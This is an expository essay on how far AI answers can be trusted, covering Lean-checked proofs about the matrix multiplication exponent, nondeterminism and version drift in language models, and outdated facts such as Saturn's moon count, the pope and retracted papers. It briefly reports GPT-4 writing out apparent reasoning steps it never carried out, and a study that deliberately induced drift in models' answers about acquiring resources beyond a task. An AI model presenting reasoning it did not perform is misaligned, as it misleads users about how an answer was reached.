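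Mathematicians slowly lowered the upper limit on ω. Coppersmith and Winograd proved in 1990 that ω is below 2.375477, and by 2024 the record was about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Human researchers soon obtained the result independently and extended it to every field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Shpilka (2026) wrote an account for other specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that ω is also at least 9/4.

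The proof of the lower bound works by contradiction. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that a faster method would make it possible to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. This would shrink the networks below the minimum size that companion papers prove they must have.

The formal theorem is that ω equals 9/4 over every field. It covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, with each operation counted as one step, and that must compute the matrix product exactly. The written paper also allows division and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for every size of matrix. The Lean version leaves out both. Maier notes that leaving out division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change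 it over infinite fields.

Every earlier theorem about ω remained true when the answer turned out to be 9/4. For example, ω is still below 2.375477 and below 2.372, since 2.25 is less than both. These theorems are now weaker than the best result, just as Heawood's five-colour theorem is weaker than the four-colour theorem. Prove2Me, a platform on which AI agents formalize published mathematics, lists a proof that ω is below 2.3737 among its projects. That proof is still valid, although nobody needs the bound as a record any more.

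Many researchers had to give up their expectation that ω was exactly 2. Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in that value, but he was sceptical because he knew of no strong argument for either 2 or a larger number. The theorems of 2024 placed ω between 2 and about 2.371, so both 2 and 9/4 were possible. The confidence came from researchers' judgement of what the evidence suggested. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns would take 100 million operations with an exponent of 2, and takes a billion with 9/4.

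A theorem that begins "if ω = 2, then …" is also still true, although its condition is false. Results that state a running time in terms of ω are now more precise, because readers can replace ω with 9/4.

The wording of a question therefore matters even in mathematics. "ω is below 2.372" is a mathematical result. "The best known upper bound on ω is about 2.371" is an empirical claim about what people have proved, which was true in 2024 and false by late 2026. A chatbot whose training data ended in the summer of 2026 could correctly answer from its weights that ω is below 2.372, but then give an outdated figure for the best known bound. It might also report that most researchers expect ω to be 2. Unlike the first answer, the other two can go out of date, as a count of Saturn's moons can.

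### Whether Lean proved the intended theorem

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. Two lines of code in the post define a statement about any four natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*: if `n ≥ 3`, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ.

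This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But the formal statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition because it only states the claim and doesn't prove it.

Somebody would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the author had typed `n < 0` instead of `n ≥ 3`, no natural number would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

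Checking the statement is easy when it is two lines long and uses only Mathlib's definitions, but it can be much harder. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He regards the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is good evidence, because a wrong definition would often make such an elaborate theorem false, but it relies on a judgement about which mistakes are likely, and the kernel does not check that judgement.

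Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. Buzzard reported on Xena that this was true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated the main theorem. In one paper, the main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, while the Lean code proves only a corollary. Readers who see "checked in Lean" therefore have to ask which statement was checked.

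### The rule-following objection

Tanswell and Berg's philosophical objection to proofs by language models would apply however reliable the models became. Their argument resembles Kripke's about quus, an invented function that matches addition for small numbers and differs for large ones. A model's text about addition may fit addition in every case anyone has examined, yet nobody can be confident that the model has the same concept as human mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg conclude that a model's proofs can't provide properly mathematical justification. They argue that having people check the proofs doesn't solve the problem, because a language model's proof is harder to check than a person's. They also argue that translating the proofs into a formal language doesn't solve it.

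One reply is that Lean doesn't use the model's concept of addition. The kernel applies fixed rules to the definition in the library, so it would reject a step that was valid for quus but not for plus. This reply works well for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had vetted its formal statement, which was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed. For the classification of finite simple groups, AI also wrote definitions on which the statement depends. Tanswell and Berg's doubt therefore applies to the meaning of the theorem itself, and the obvious remedy is a careful human reading.

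Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, so if it disqualifies language models, it might disqualify everyone. A supporter of the objection could answer that mathematicians' concepts stay aligned because they train together and correct one another. But people could also correct the formal statements that machines write, provided they read them.

The objection also applies only to mathematical justification, which Tanswell and Berg distinguish from being well justified in general. Their example is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. Each round of the test involves a random choice, and a number that is not prime passes a round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a trillion. Mathematicians still don't count a pass as a proof, although long proofs by people contain errors far more often than that. Tanswell and Berg also allow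 that someone can be very well justified in believing a theorem because an expert has vouched for it. If they are right, nobody yet has mathematical justification for the Riemann hypothesis, but a person who relies on the checkers may still know that it is true.

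## The same question asked again, and asked of a later version

The number 17,077 is prime, so if a chatbot calls it prime in March and not prime in June, only the chatbot can have changed. Questions like this let us distinguish changes in the chatbot from changes in the world. A proof assistant could settle them, but most people who ask a chatbot such a question just take its answer.

### Why answers vary with the randomness turned off

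A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, gave a New York judge three different answers to the same calculation. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which should end the variation that comes from sampling, but in practice the answers can still differ.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The company sent the model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, but one different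 token can change all the text that follows.

The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. In Python, `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0 because rounding the first sum drops the 0.1, while `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1.

A model calculates the score of every possible next token from many such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that answers vary because parts of the chip finish in a random order. The server would produce the same output if it were given exactly the same batch, but users can't control which requests are processed with theirs.

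When the company made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. The change also made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often batching changes a token. They ran texts through a small model one at a time, repeated this as a control, and then ran the texts in batches of 32. Repeating the single-text run never changed a token. Batching changed the most probable token at 320 of 32,640 steps in one common 16-bit number format, at 45 steps in a more precise 16-bit format, and at none in a 32-bit format. In another run, all 62 changes came at steps where the two leading candidates had nearly equal scores. In the invented Saturn example, 274 has a clear lead over 146,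 so rounding would hardly ever reverse their order.

One change in a hundred steps is enough to affect many long answers. When small models solved school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of their written solutions differed somewhere depending on whether the problem was run alone or in a batch. Extra training reduced this to 38.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by one to three points. The effect is also easy to miss. One model showed no disturbance at any batch size tested with texts of 512 tokens, but did at some batch sizes with texts of 384 tokens.

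Developers have some control over this variation. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns them that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. It lets them set a seed, the starting value for the random draws, and gives them a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes on OpenAI's side. But *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching when someone else runs the server.

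Different wording matters little if the final answer stays the same. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) therefore uses repeated multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, and records separately whether the model gives the same answer again and whether that answer is correct. It is a further question whether agreement between runs is any evidence of truth.

### The ORCA benchmark

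In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues put 500 practical calculation questions to five chatbots in October 2025. Each question matched a calculator on the website Omni Calculator, and an answer counted as correct only if, once rounded, it equalled the result the website displays. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63 per cent right, xAI's Grok 4 62.8, DeepSeek V3.2 52, ChatGPT-5 49.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2.

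One question was how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5 per cent a year, compounded weekly. Gemini and Grok gave the right answer, $53,892.27, while ChatGPT gave $53,908.65. ChatGPT also put the chance of matching five of six lottery balls drawn from 76 at 1 in 401,397, when the correct figure is 1 in 520,521.

Four of the seven authors belong to Omni Calculator's research team, and the company has an interest in showing that people still need calculators. The chatbots' wrong sums are still wrong, but Omni's researchers also wrote the questions, left out the most trivial ones and set the rule for rounding. Rounding and precision accounted for 34.7 per cent of the errors. Counting all of those answers as correct would raise the chatbots' average score from 54 per cent to about 70.

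Some of the benchmark's answers are also less certain than they look. In one question, a 35-year-old with $40,000 saves $500 a month until 67 at a 7 per cent annually compounded return. Omni's answer is $1,009,919.76 and Grok's was $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to a slip in how Grok calculated the growth of the $40,000, but that slip accounts for only $48. Grok's total matches, to the cent, what the saver would have if each year's $6,000 were deposited at the start of the year, while Omni's assumes deposits at the end. The question doesn't specify the timing, so the disagreement is much like the one between the two calculators that interpret 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) differently. Another question asks how heavy a six-week-old puppy will be as an adult, and Omni's answer comes from a rule of thumb that may not hold for a particular dog.

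The researchers sometimes told a chatbot that it was wrong and asked it to try again. In their example, the chatbot had made a mistake with the equations 5*x* + 3*y* = 1 and 6*x* + 5*y* = 5, and they told it that *x* was actually −1.629. But *x* is −10/7, or about −1.429, so a chatbot that accepted the correction would still have been wrong. The researchers left these second tries out of the scores and published no success rate for them. Second tries like these would not measure repeatability anyway, because the hint becomes part of the text that the model continues. For that, the researchers would have had to ask the original question again in a new conversation.

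### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

ORCA's scores apply to five products as they were in October 2025, and later versions may do better or worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known demonstration of this, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers asked each version whether 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, were prime or not, and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

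Sampling can't explain a fall of 33 points. If two runs on the same *n* questions have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, chance gives the difference between them a standard error of at most

√[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*],

which here is about two points.

The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to reason. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, and it called nearly every number composite. Of all the numbers tested, 49.9 per cent were composites it labelled correctly and 48.8 per cent were primes it wrongly called composite. (The paper gives the total as 99.7 per cent, but it is 98.7.) Half the numbers in the test were composite, so always answering "composite" would score 50 per cent without any arithmetic.

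The first version of the paper had tested only primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized it in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its abilities mainly in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, but developers regularly adjust its behaviour afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. The March version often only appeared to work through the problem. For 19,997, it listed the primes to divide by, then called the number prime without dividing by any of them. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that OpenAI had changed only which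 answer the model tended to guess.

The 84 per cent in the revised paper does not fit that conclusion, because a model that called everything prime would have scored 50. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, which leaves only about one in nineteen of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites in that range, more than half of which are even. The March version correctly rejected 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because 5 divides it. Apparently it could find small factors and guessed when there were none, so the critics' claim that all the versions were equally bad is true only for numbers without small factors.

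Their main point still stands, because the test does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0. Most of the March version's advantage therefore came from writing out steps, and the June version might have done the same with a different prompt. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summed up the change as a need for slightly different prompts. As they had already acknowledged, this distinction does little to help someone who relies on the answer. The same question now got a worse answer, and the user had no way of knowing that it needed new wording.

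A stable average can also hide many changed answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, and 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Some of these changes may be due to sampling, but the paper reports no repeat run of the exam with the same version to show how many. On an opinion survey, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions, compared with 2.8 per cent when the March version was run twice and 7.0 per cent when the June version was. The survey questions have no fixed right answers, but the repeat runs show that most of the change came from the new version.

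### A dated version that seemed to change

Both versions of GPT-4 were snapshots, fixed versions that OpenAI had labelled by date. If a company changed the weights behind a dated name without saying so, even that label would not reliably identify the model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports what looks like such a silent update.

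In Liu's experiment, one model wrote answers in eleven styles, such as reasoning by analogy, and GPT-4o compared them with a standard step-by-step answer. A program raised the weight of a style that won and lowered the weight of one that lost. Liu tested whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to image tasks by comparing two lists of style weights, *v* from training on image tasks alone and *t* from training on text first and then on images. The measure is the size of *t* − *v* divided by the size of *v*, which is zero if nothing carried over.

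In May 2026 the measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs, with a low of 0.74. In June the same procedure on the same dated version, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, gave exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

At least two other explanations fit the results better. Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary service, which may have failed or sent the requests to a different model. The program may also have stopped receiving usable verdicts. Every run involves many random choices, so even a GPT-4o with new preferences should have produced slightly different weights each time. The weights were instead exactly zero in every run, as one would expect if they had never moved. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result, which had zeros for both preference and accuracy, as a data artifact.

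On 27 June Liu repeated the experiment with the same dated version through another service. The effect returned, averaging 1.25 over five runs. If OpenAI had changed the version after May, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks. Liu reasonably argues from this rerun that the original effect did not come from the intermediary. The rerun also makes a silent update less likely. Nicely had traced the Pentium's fault by the same kind of substitution. Here, changing the service removed the fault, which suggests that the model did not cause it.

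Outsiders can sometimes test for a substitution directly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions a technique that compares a service's outputs under repeatable settings to detect whether the provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model.

### Measuring drift against repeat runs

Drift is a change over time in the answers given under the same product or model name. Detecting it requires knowing how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares this to checking a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice.

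Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, asked two small open models how they would behave in situations such as being offered more resources than a task needs. The original models and versions given various kinds of further training each answered every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The difference was large enough to look like a real change in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce.

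Kaplan used this variation to calculate the smallest drift that the test would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 times the standard error. That drift was about three points for the steadiest model and between 6.5 and 11 points for the others. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. A report that a model "has not changed" therefore means little unless it also gives the size of change that the test could have missed.

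Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training the models on subtly harmful medical advice. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers. When three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful, it gave acceptable answers about its own interests only 1.2 points less often than when all the advice was correct, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. Two people using the same version could therefore get very different answers if one service had turned reasoning off to save money.

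These questions were about a model's tendencies, and Kaplan caused the drift himself, so the results don't show how often companies' updates make factual answers worse. But the method would work just as well for questions about prime numbers. A tester would run the old version twice and the new version once, and count as drift only the change that exceeds the difference between the two old runs.

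### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

A developer who asks for `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` should always get the same weights. Companies also offer undated names, called aliases, which they can redirect to newer weights. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The product name in a chat app works much like an alias. In 2023 Willison complained that nobody could build dependable software on OpenAI's models because they changed every few months without proper release notes.

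Even a snapshot fixes only the weights. The system prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools and the batching can all change around it.

Companies also stop running old versions. In 2023, according to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, but the GPT-4o snapshot that Liu used was still available in June 2026, nearly two years after its date. Once a company stops running a model whose weights it has never released, nobody outside the company can run it again. By contrast, anyone with a working TI-82 can still repeat a calculation from the 1990s.

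According to Hydari and Iqbal, an exact rerun requires the same weights, the same full input text, the same procedure for choosing tokens, the same random numbers and the same numerical environment. If all of these are the same, the output will be too, but the others don't help without the weights.

A saved conversation records the model's answer but not how likely the model was to give it. In the Saturn example, a transcript with the correct answer, 293, would look the same whether the model gave that number in 15 of 100 conversations or in 95. Finding out requires asking the same version many more times, which nobody outside the company can do once that version is retired.

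Models with public weights avoid this problem, because anyone who has kept the weights can run the same model again. Thinking Machines Lab and Kaplan both used such models. But if the model searched the web before answering, a rerun would also need the pages as they stood that day, because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, fixing the seed does not stop web pages from changing.

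## Saturn's moons, a new pope and retracted papers: answers that go out of date

A chatbot that gives the same answer in every run can still be wrong next month, because the correct answer to an empirical question may change while the model's weights stay the same. Proved theorems don't go out of date this way, but astronomers find more moons, popes die and journals retract papers, and a model trained before the change keeps giving the old answer.

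### From 82 moons to 293

Christiaan Huygens discovered Titan, Saturn's largest moon, in 1655. Astronomers knew of eight moons by 1848 and nine by 1899, and the Voyager probes brought the total to 17 in the early 1980s. Most of the moons found since then are a few kilometres wide and too faint to show up in a single photograph. To find them, astronomers take many long exposures, shift each one to follow Saturn's movement across the sky, and add them together so that the light of anything travelling with the planet builds up in one spot.

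In October 2019 a batch of twenty raised the count from 62 to 82. Science News' *With 20 new moons, Saturn now has the most* reported that this put Saturn ahead of Jupiter, which had 79. The later additions determine the best answer that a model can give from its weights alone:

| Training data ends | Best possible answer | Moons missing from the present 293 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 to November 2021 | 82 | 211 |
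| November 2021 to early May 2023 | 83 | 210 |
| Late May 2023 to 10 March 2025 | 146 | 147 |
| 11 March 2025 to 15 March 2026 | 274 | 19 |
| 16 March to 8 April 2026 | 285 | 8 |
| 9 April to 16 June 2026 | 292 | 1 |
| 17 June 2026 or later | 293 | 0 |

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 belongs in the first row, since its training data mostly ended in September 2021. Claude Opus 3 belongs in the third row and Claude Fable 5 in the fourth. Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026, so the count could be 292 or 293 moons, depending on whether their data ends before or after 17 June, when astronomers added one. That moon is a small body inside one of the rings, and the Cassini spacecraft had observed it before its mission ended in 2017.

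The credit for discovering some of these moons has also changed. UBC's *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* (2025), a press release from the discoverers' university, needed a correction within a week. The Minor Planet Center had matched 21 of the 128 moons to objects that another team, led by Scott Sheppard, had observed from 2004 onwards and then lost, so that team received the official credit for discovering them. A model trained on the first version of the release would have the right total but would credit those 21 moons to the wrong team.

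### Why a training cutoff is not a clean date

The table gives the best case, and a model may do worse because older figures outnumber the newest one in its training data.

For a rough estimate of the problem's size, suppose websites had published pages about Saturn's moons at a steady rate since October 2019 and never updated them. In a collection ending on 30 June 2026, about 27 per cent of the pages would give 146, which was the current figure for nearly 22 months. Only about half of one per cent would give 293, which had been current for less than two weeks. Real publishing is less even. A batch of 128 moons probably attracts more coverage than a single moonlet, so the newest figure may be even rarer than this estimate.

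Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured this effect by checking which month's version of Wikipedia articles each model gave the highest probability. That version was often considerably older than the developer's stated cutoff. They found that this happens because new crawls of the web contain a good deal of old text, and because the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so an old version of an article can enter the training data many times.

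Some pages mix figures from different periods. NASA's facts page gave Saturn 146 moons at the top and "80-plus" further down, which was right between 2019 and 2023. *Saturn Has 146 Moons*, Novak's article for Discover magazine, gave 293 as the number of moons in the whole solar system. Saturn's count alone is now 293, so a model or search engine that looks for "293 moons" may find a page that gives the number as the solar system's total.

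A model can learn from the dates on many pages that one count replaced another, so it doesn't have to repeat the most common figure. But a cutoff of June 2026 does not guarantee that the model will answer as a well-informed person would have that month.

### Three assistants and the wrong pope

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. The answer to "Who is the Pope?" had been the same for twelve years, so nearly everything a model had learned about the current pope became outdated at once. Saturn's moon count changed because of new evidence, whereas here the fact itself changed.

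On 28 May, journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle got an answer from ChatGPT that gave Francis as the current leader of the Catholic Church. The Dutch broadcaster NOS got the same answer from Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot over the next two days. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death, 21 April.

These answers come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added.

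They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31 per cent, and an entirely true answer could still fail on it, so the 45 per cent is not the share of false answers. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20 per cent. The rate of these accuracy problems was similar for all four assistants, at 18 to 22 per cent, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with at most 24 per cent for each of the others.

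The results also varied with how quickly the facts were changing. Not counting problems with sourcing, journalists found significant issues in 47 per cent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, a figure that rose for weeks. The share was 9 per cent for the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup, which was settled years in advance. The speed of change doesn't explain everything, since the share was 40 per cent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which mainly requires judgement.

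Some answers described past events as if they were still to come. When the journalists asked in May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT both treated Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024 as something that might still happen. In June, Copilot wrote that two delayed NASA astronauts were expected back in February 2025.

The journalists who rated the answers worked for organizations that want more control over how assistants use their material, which may have made them strict. They also did not rate human-written answers for comparison. Neither point casts doubt on the mistake about the pope, which anyone could check.

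The BBC had run a smaller test on its own in December 2024, when 51 per cent of 362 answers had significant issues. In the new round, the share fell to 37 per cent of 237 answers. The standard error of that difference is about four points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems, from 31 to 25 per cent, could be. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison probably understates the progress if paid versions are better.

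EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures from October 2025. The article also reported that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The journalists tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and developers have since replaced both models several times. The 45 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how today's assistants would do, and no later round of the study has produced a better one.

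### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer stands behind it, usually because of a serious error or misconduct. The paper generally stays online with a notice attached. Retraction removes the paper as a reason to believe its conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. It is therefore a defeater for anyone whose belief rests on the paper, but readers who never hear of the retraction keep relying on the withdrawn evidence.

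Language models are poorly suited to reporting retractions, because the paper, its press release and the articles about it may all be in the training data, while the retraction notice is a short text that appeared later.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to assess the quality of 217 papers 30 times each. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and each had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. The model rated 190 of the papers "world leading", "internationally excellent" or close to it. It criticized most of the other 27 for ordinary academic weaknesses.

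The 30 repeats rule out bad luck in the sampling. A user who asked again to be safe would still have got no warning, and might have taken the agreement between the answers as confirmation.

In a second test, the researchers took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. Some of these may well have been correct, since a flawed study can reach a true conclusion. But at least one claim that received positive answers had been known to be false for more than a decade, so there would have been ample time for the correction to appear in the model's training data.

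Tools that search the literature can still rely on retracted papers. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Four research tools that look up papers before answering all cited some of them without mentioning the retractions: Consensus cited 18, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five. After Consensus added retraction data to its search engine, it cited five in a repeat of the test. A published list of retractions can fix this fault for every user at once, as a new table fixed the Pentium, but only if journals report their retractions and the developer uses the list.

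### How fast medical advice changes

Retractions are rare compared with ordinary revision. In medicine, researchers have measured how often later trials overturn accepted treatments and how long official advice stays valid.

Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40 per cent), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Researchers tend to test the practices they have doubts about, so the 40 per cent figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole.

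Shekelle and colleagues (2001) asked experts whether 17 clinical guidelines from a US government agency were still valid. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years, and that 90 per cent are still valid after 3.6. If guidelines went out of date at a constant rate, with half gone after 5.8 years, the share still valid after *t* years would be

0.5^(*t*/5.8),

and it would fall to 90 per cent after less than eleven months. The true pattern is much kinder to new guidelines and harsher to old ones. Shekelle and colleagues recommended reassessing a guideline every three years.

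Even a model whose cutoff is only a few months old may give outdated medical answers. It learned from decades of medical writing, in which an abandoned treatment may have hundreds of articles supporting it and only a few reporting the trial that ended its use. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika and colleagues (2025) turned the conclusions of systematic reviews, which pool all the studies on a question, into 16,501 questions with known answers. For 512 of these, a later review had reached a different verdict from an earlier one. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge.

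A wrong count of Saturn's moons harms nobody, but a patient who asks whether a treatment works may act on the answer. That answer may be the standard advice of ten years ago, with nothing in its wording to show it.

### What web search repairs

But current assistants can search the web, so even a model with a cutoff of January 2026 can find the figure 293. Search also gives users sources to check. In the BBC's own tests, the number of answers without a direct link to a source fell from 25 to one.

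Yet the assistants that named the wrong pope could already search. Copilot's answer linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death, which suggests that the search worked but the model failed to conclude that he was no longer pope. ChatGPT's answer had two links, one of them to an irrelevant Wikipedia article on the broadcaster Yle. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which catalogues the mistakes found in the study, the correct information was available in the source that ChatGPT cited.

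In other cases the assistant reported its source accurately, but the source was too old. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but NATO had 32 members by the time Copilot answered. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

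The newest page can still be out of date. On 7 August 2026 Space Daily published an article that gave Saturn at least 285 confirmed moons, although the count had reached 293 seven weeks before. An assistant that preferred recent pages would have picked this article over an accurate page from June. Preferring authoritative publishers isn't reliable either, since NASA's facts page still gave 146 that June. The best source is NASA JPL's catalogue, which lists each moon with its discoverer and year of discovery. An assistant has to know that the catalogue exists and that it should be trusted over a more readable page from the same agency.

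Assistants also cite sources that a careful editor would reject. Perplexity cited a Dutch satirical website on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to one of its own earlier conversations. The problem continued into 2026. In July, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that chatbots were drawing on an outlet sanctioned by the European Union. In August, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) examined which sources ten AI systems present to people who ask about Hungarian politics and public affairs, a choice that users rarely see being made.

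Sometimes an answer links to a real and suitable page that doesn't contain the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures that appeared in neither of the two sources it cited, and the journalist could hardly tell whether they were true. Readers who see a number followed by a link will normally assume that the number came from the linked page, and they have to read the page to find out otherwise. But *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. For the rest, a citation makes an answer look better supported but doesn't affect whether what they believe is true.

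Search may even have made some errors more common, by leading assistants to answer questions they used to decline. The EBU and BBC cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots refused to answer 31 per cent of questions about false claims in the news in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same year, they became nearly twice as likely to give false information.

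Stronger models should make fewer mistakes in reading a page and matching it to a claim, and there was some sign of this in 2026. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots could get the facts right but failed on context and judgement. But if every page the search returns is old and gives 285, an assistant that reads them all perfectly will still answer 285.

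### Claims that carry a date

Making a claim less exact can keep it from going out of date. ESA's *Saturn's moons* gives the planet "over 250 moons", which was true when the count was 274 and is still true at 293. Another version of NASA's facts page, *Saturn Moons*, gives only "hundreds". Space Daily's "at least 285" was literally true on the day it appeared, though the count was already eight higher. Such lower bounds stay true as long as the count only grows, but they give the reader less information.

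An answer can keep the exact figure if it includes a date. *Six Moons of Saturn* (Bonnell, Chirenti and colleagues, 2026), the entry for 11 August in NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day, reports that Saturn had 293 confirmed moons as of June 2026. That statement will stay true even if astronomers announce fifty more next year. The same goes for "as of March 2025, Saturn had 274 known moons", except that the number was 146 until 11 March. When a number can change overnight, the claim needs the day as well as the month. A count of moons also needs the word "known" or "confirmed", because the moons that astronomers announced in 2026 were already circling Saturn in March 2025.

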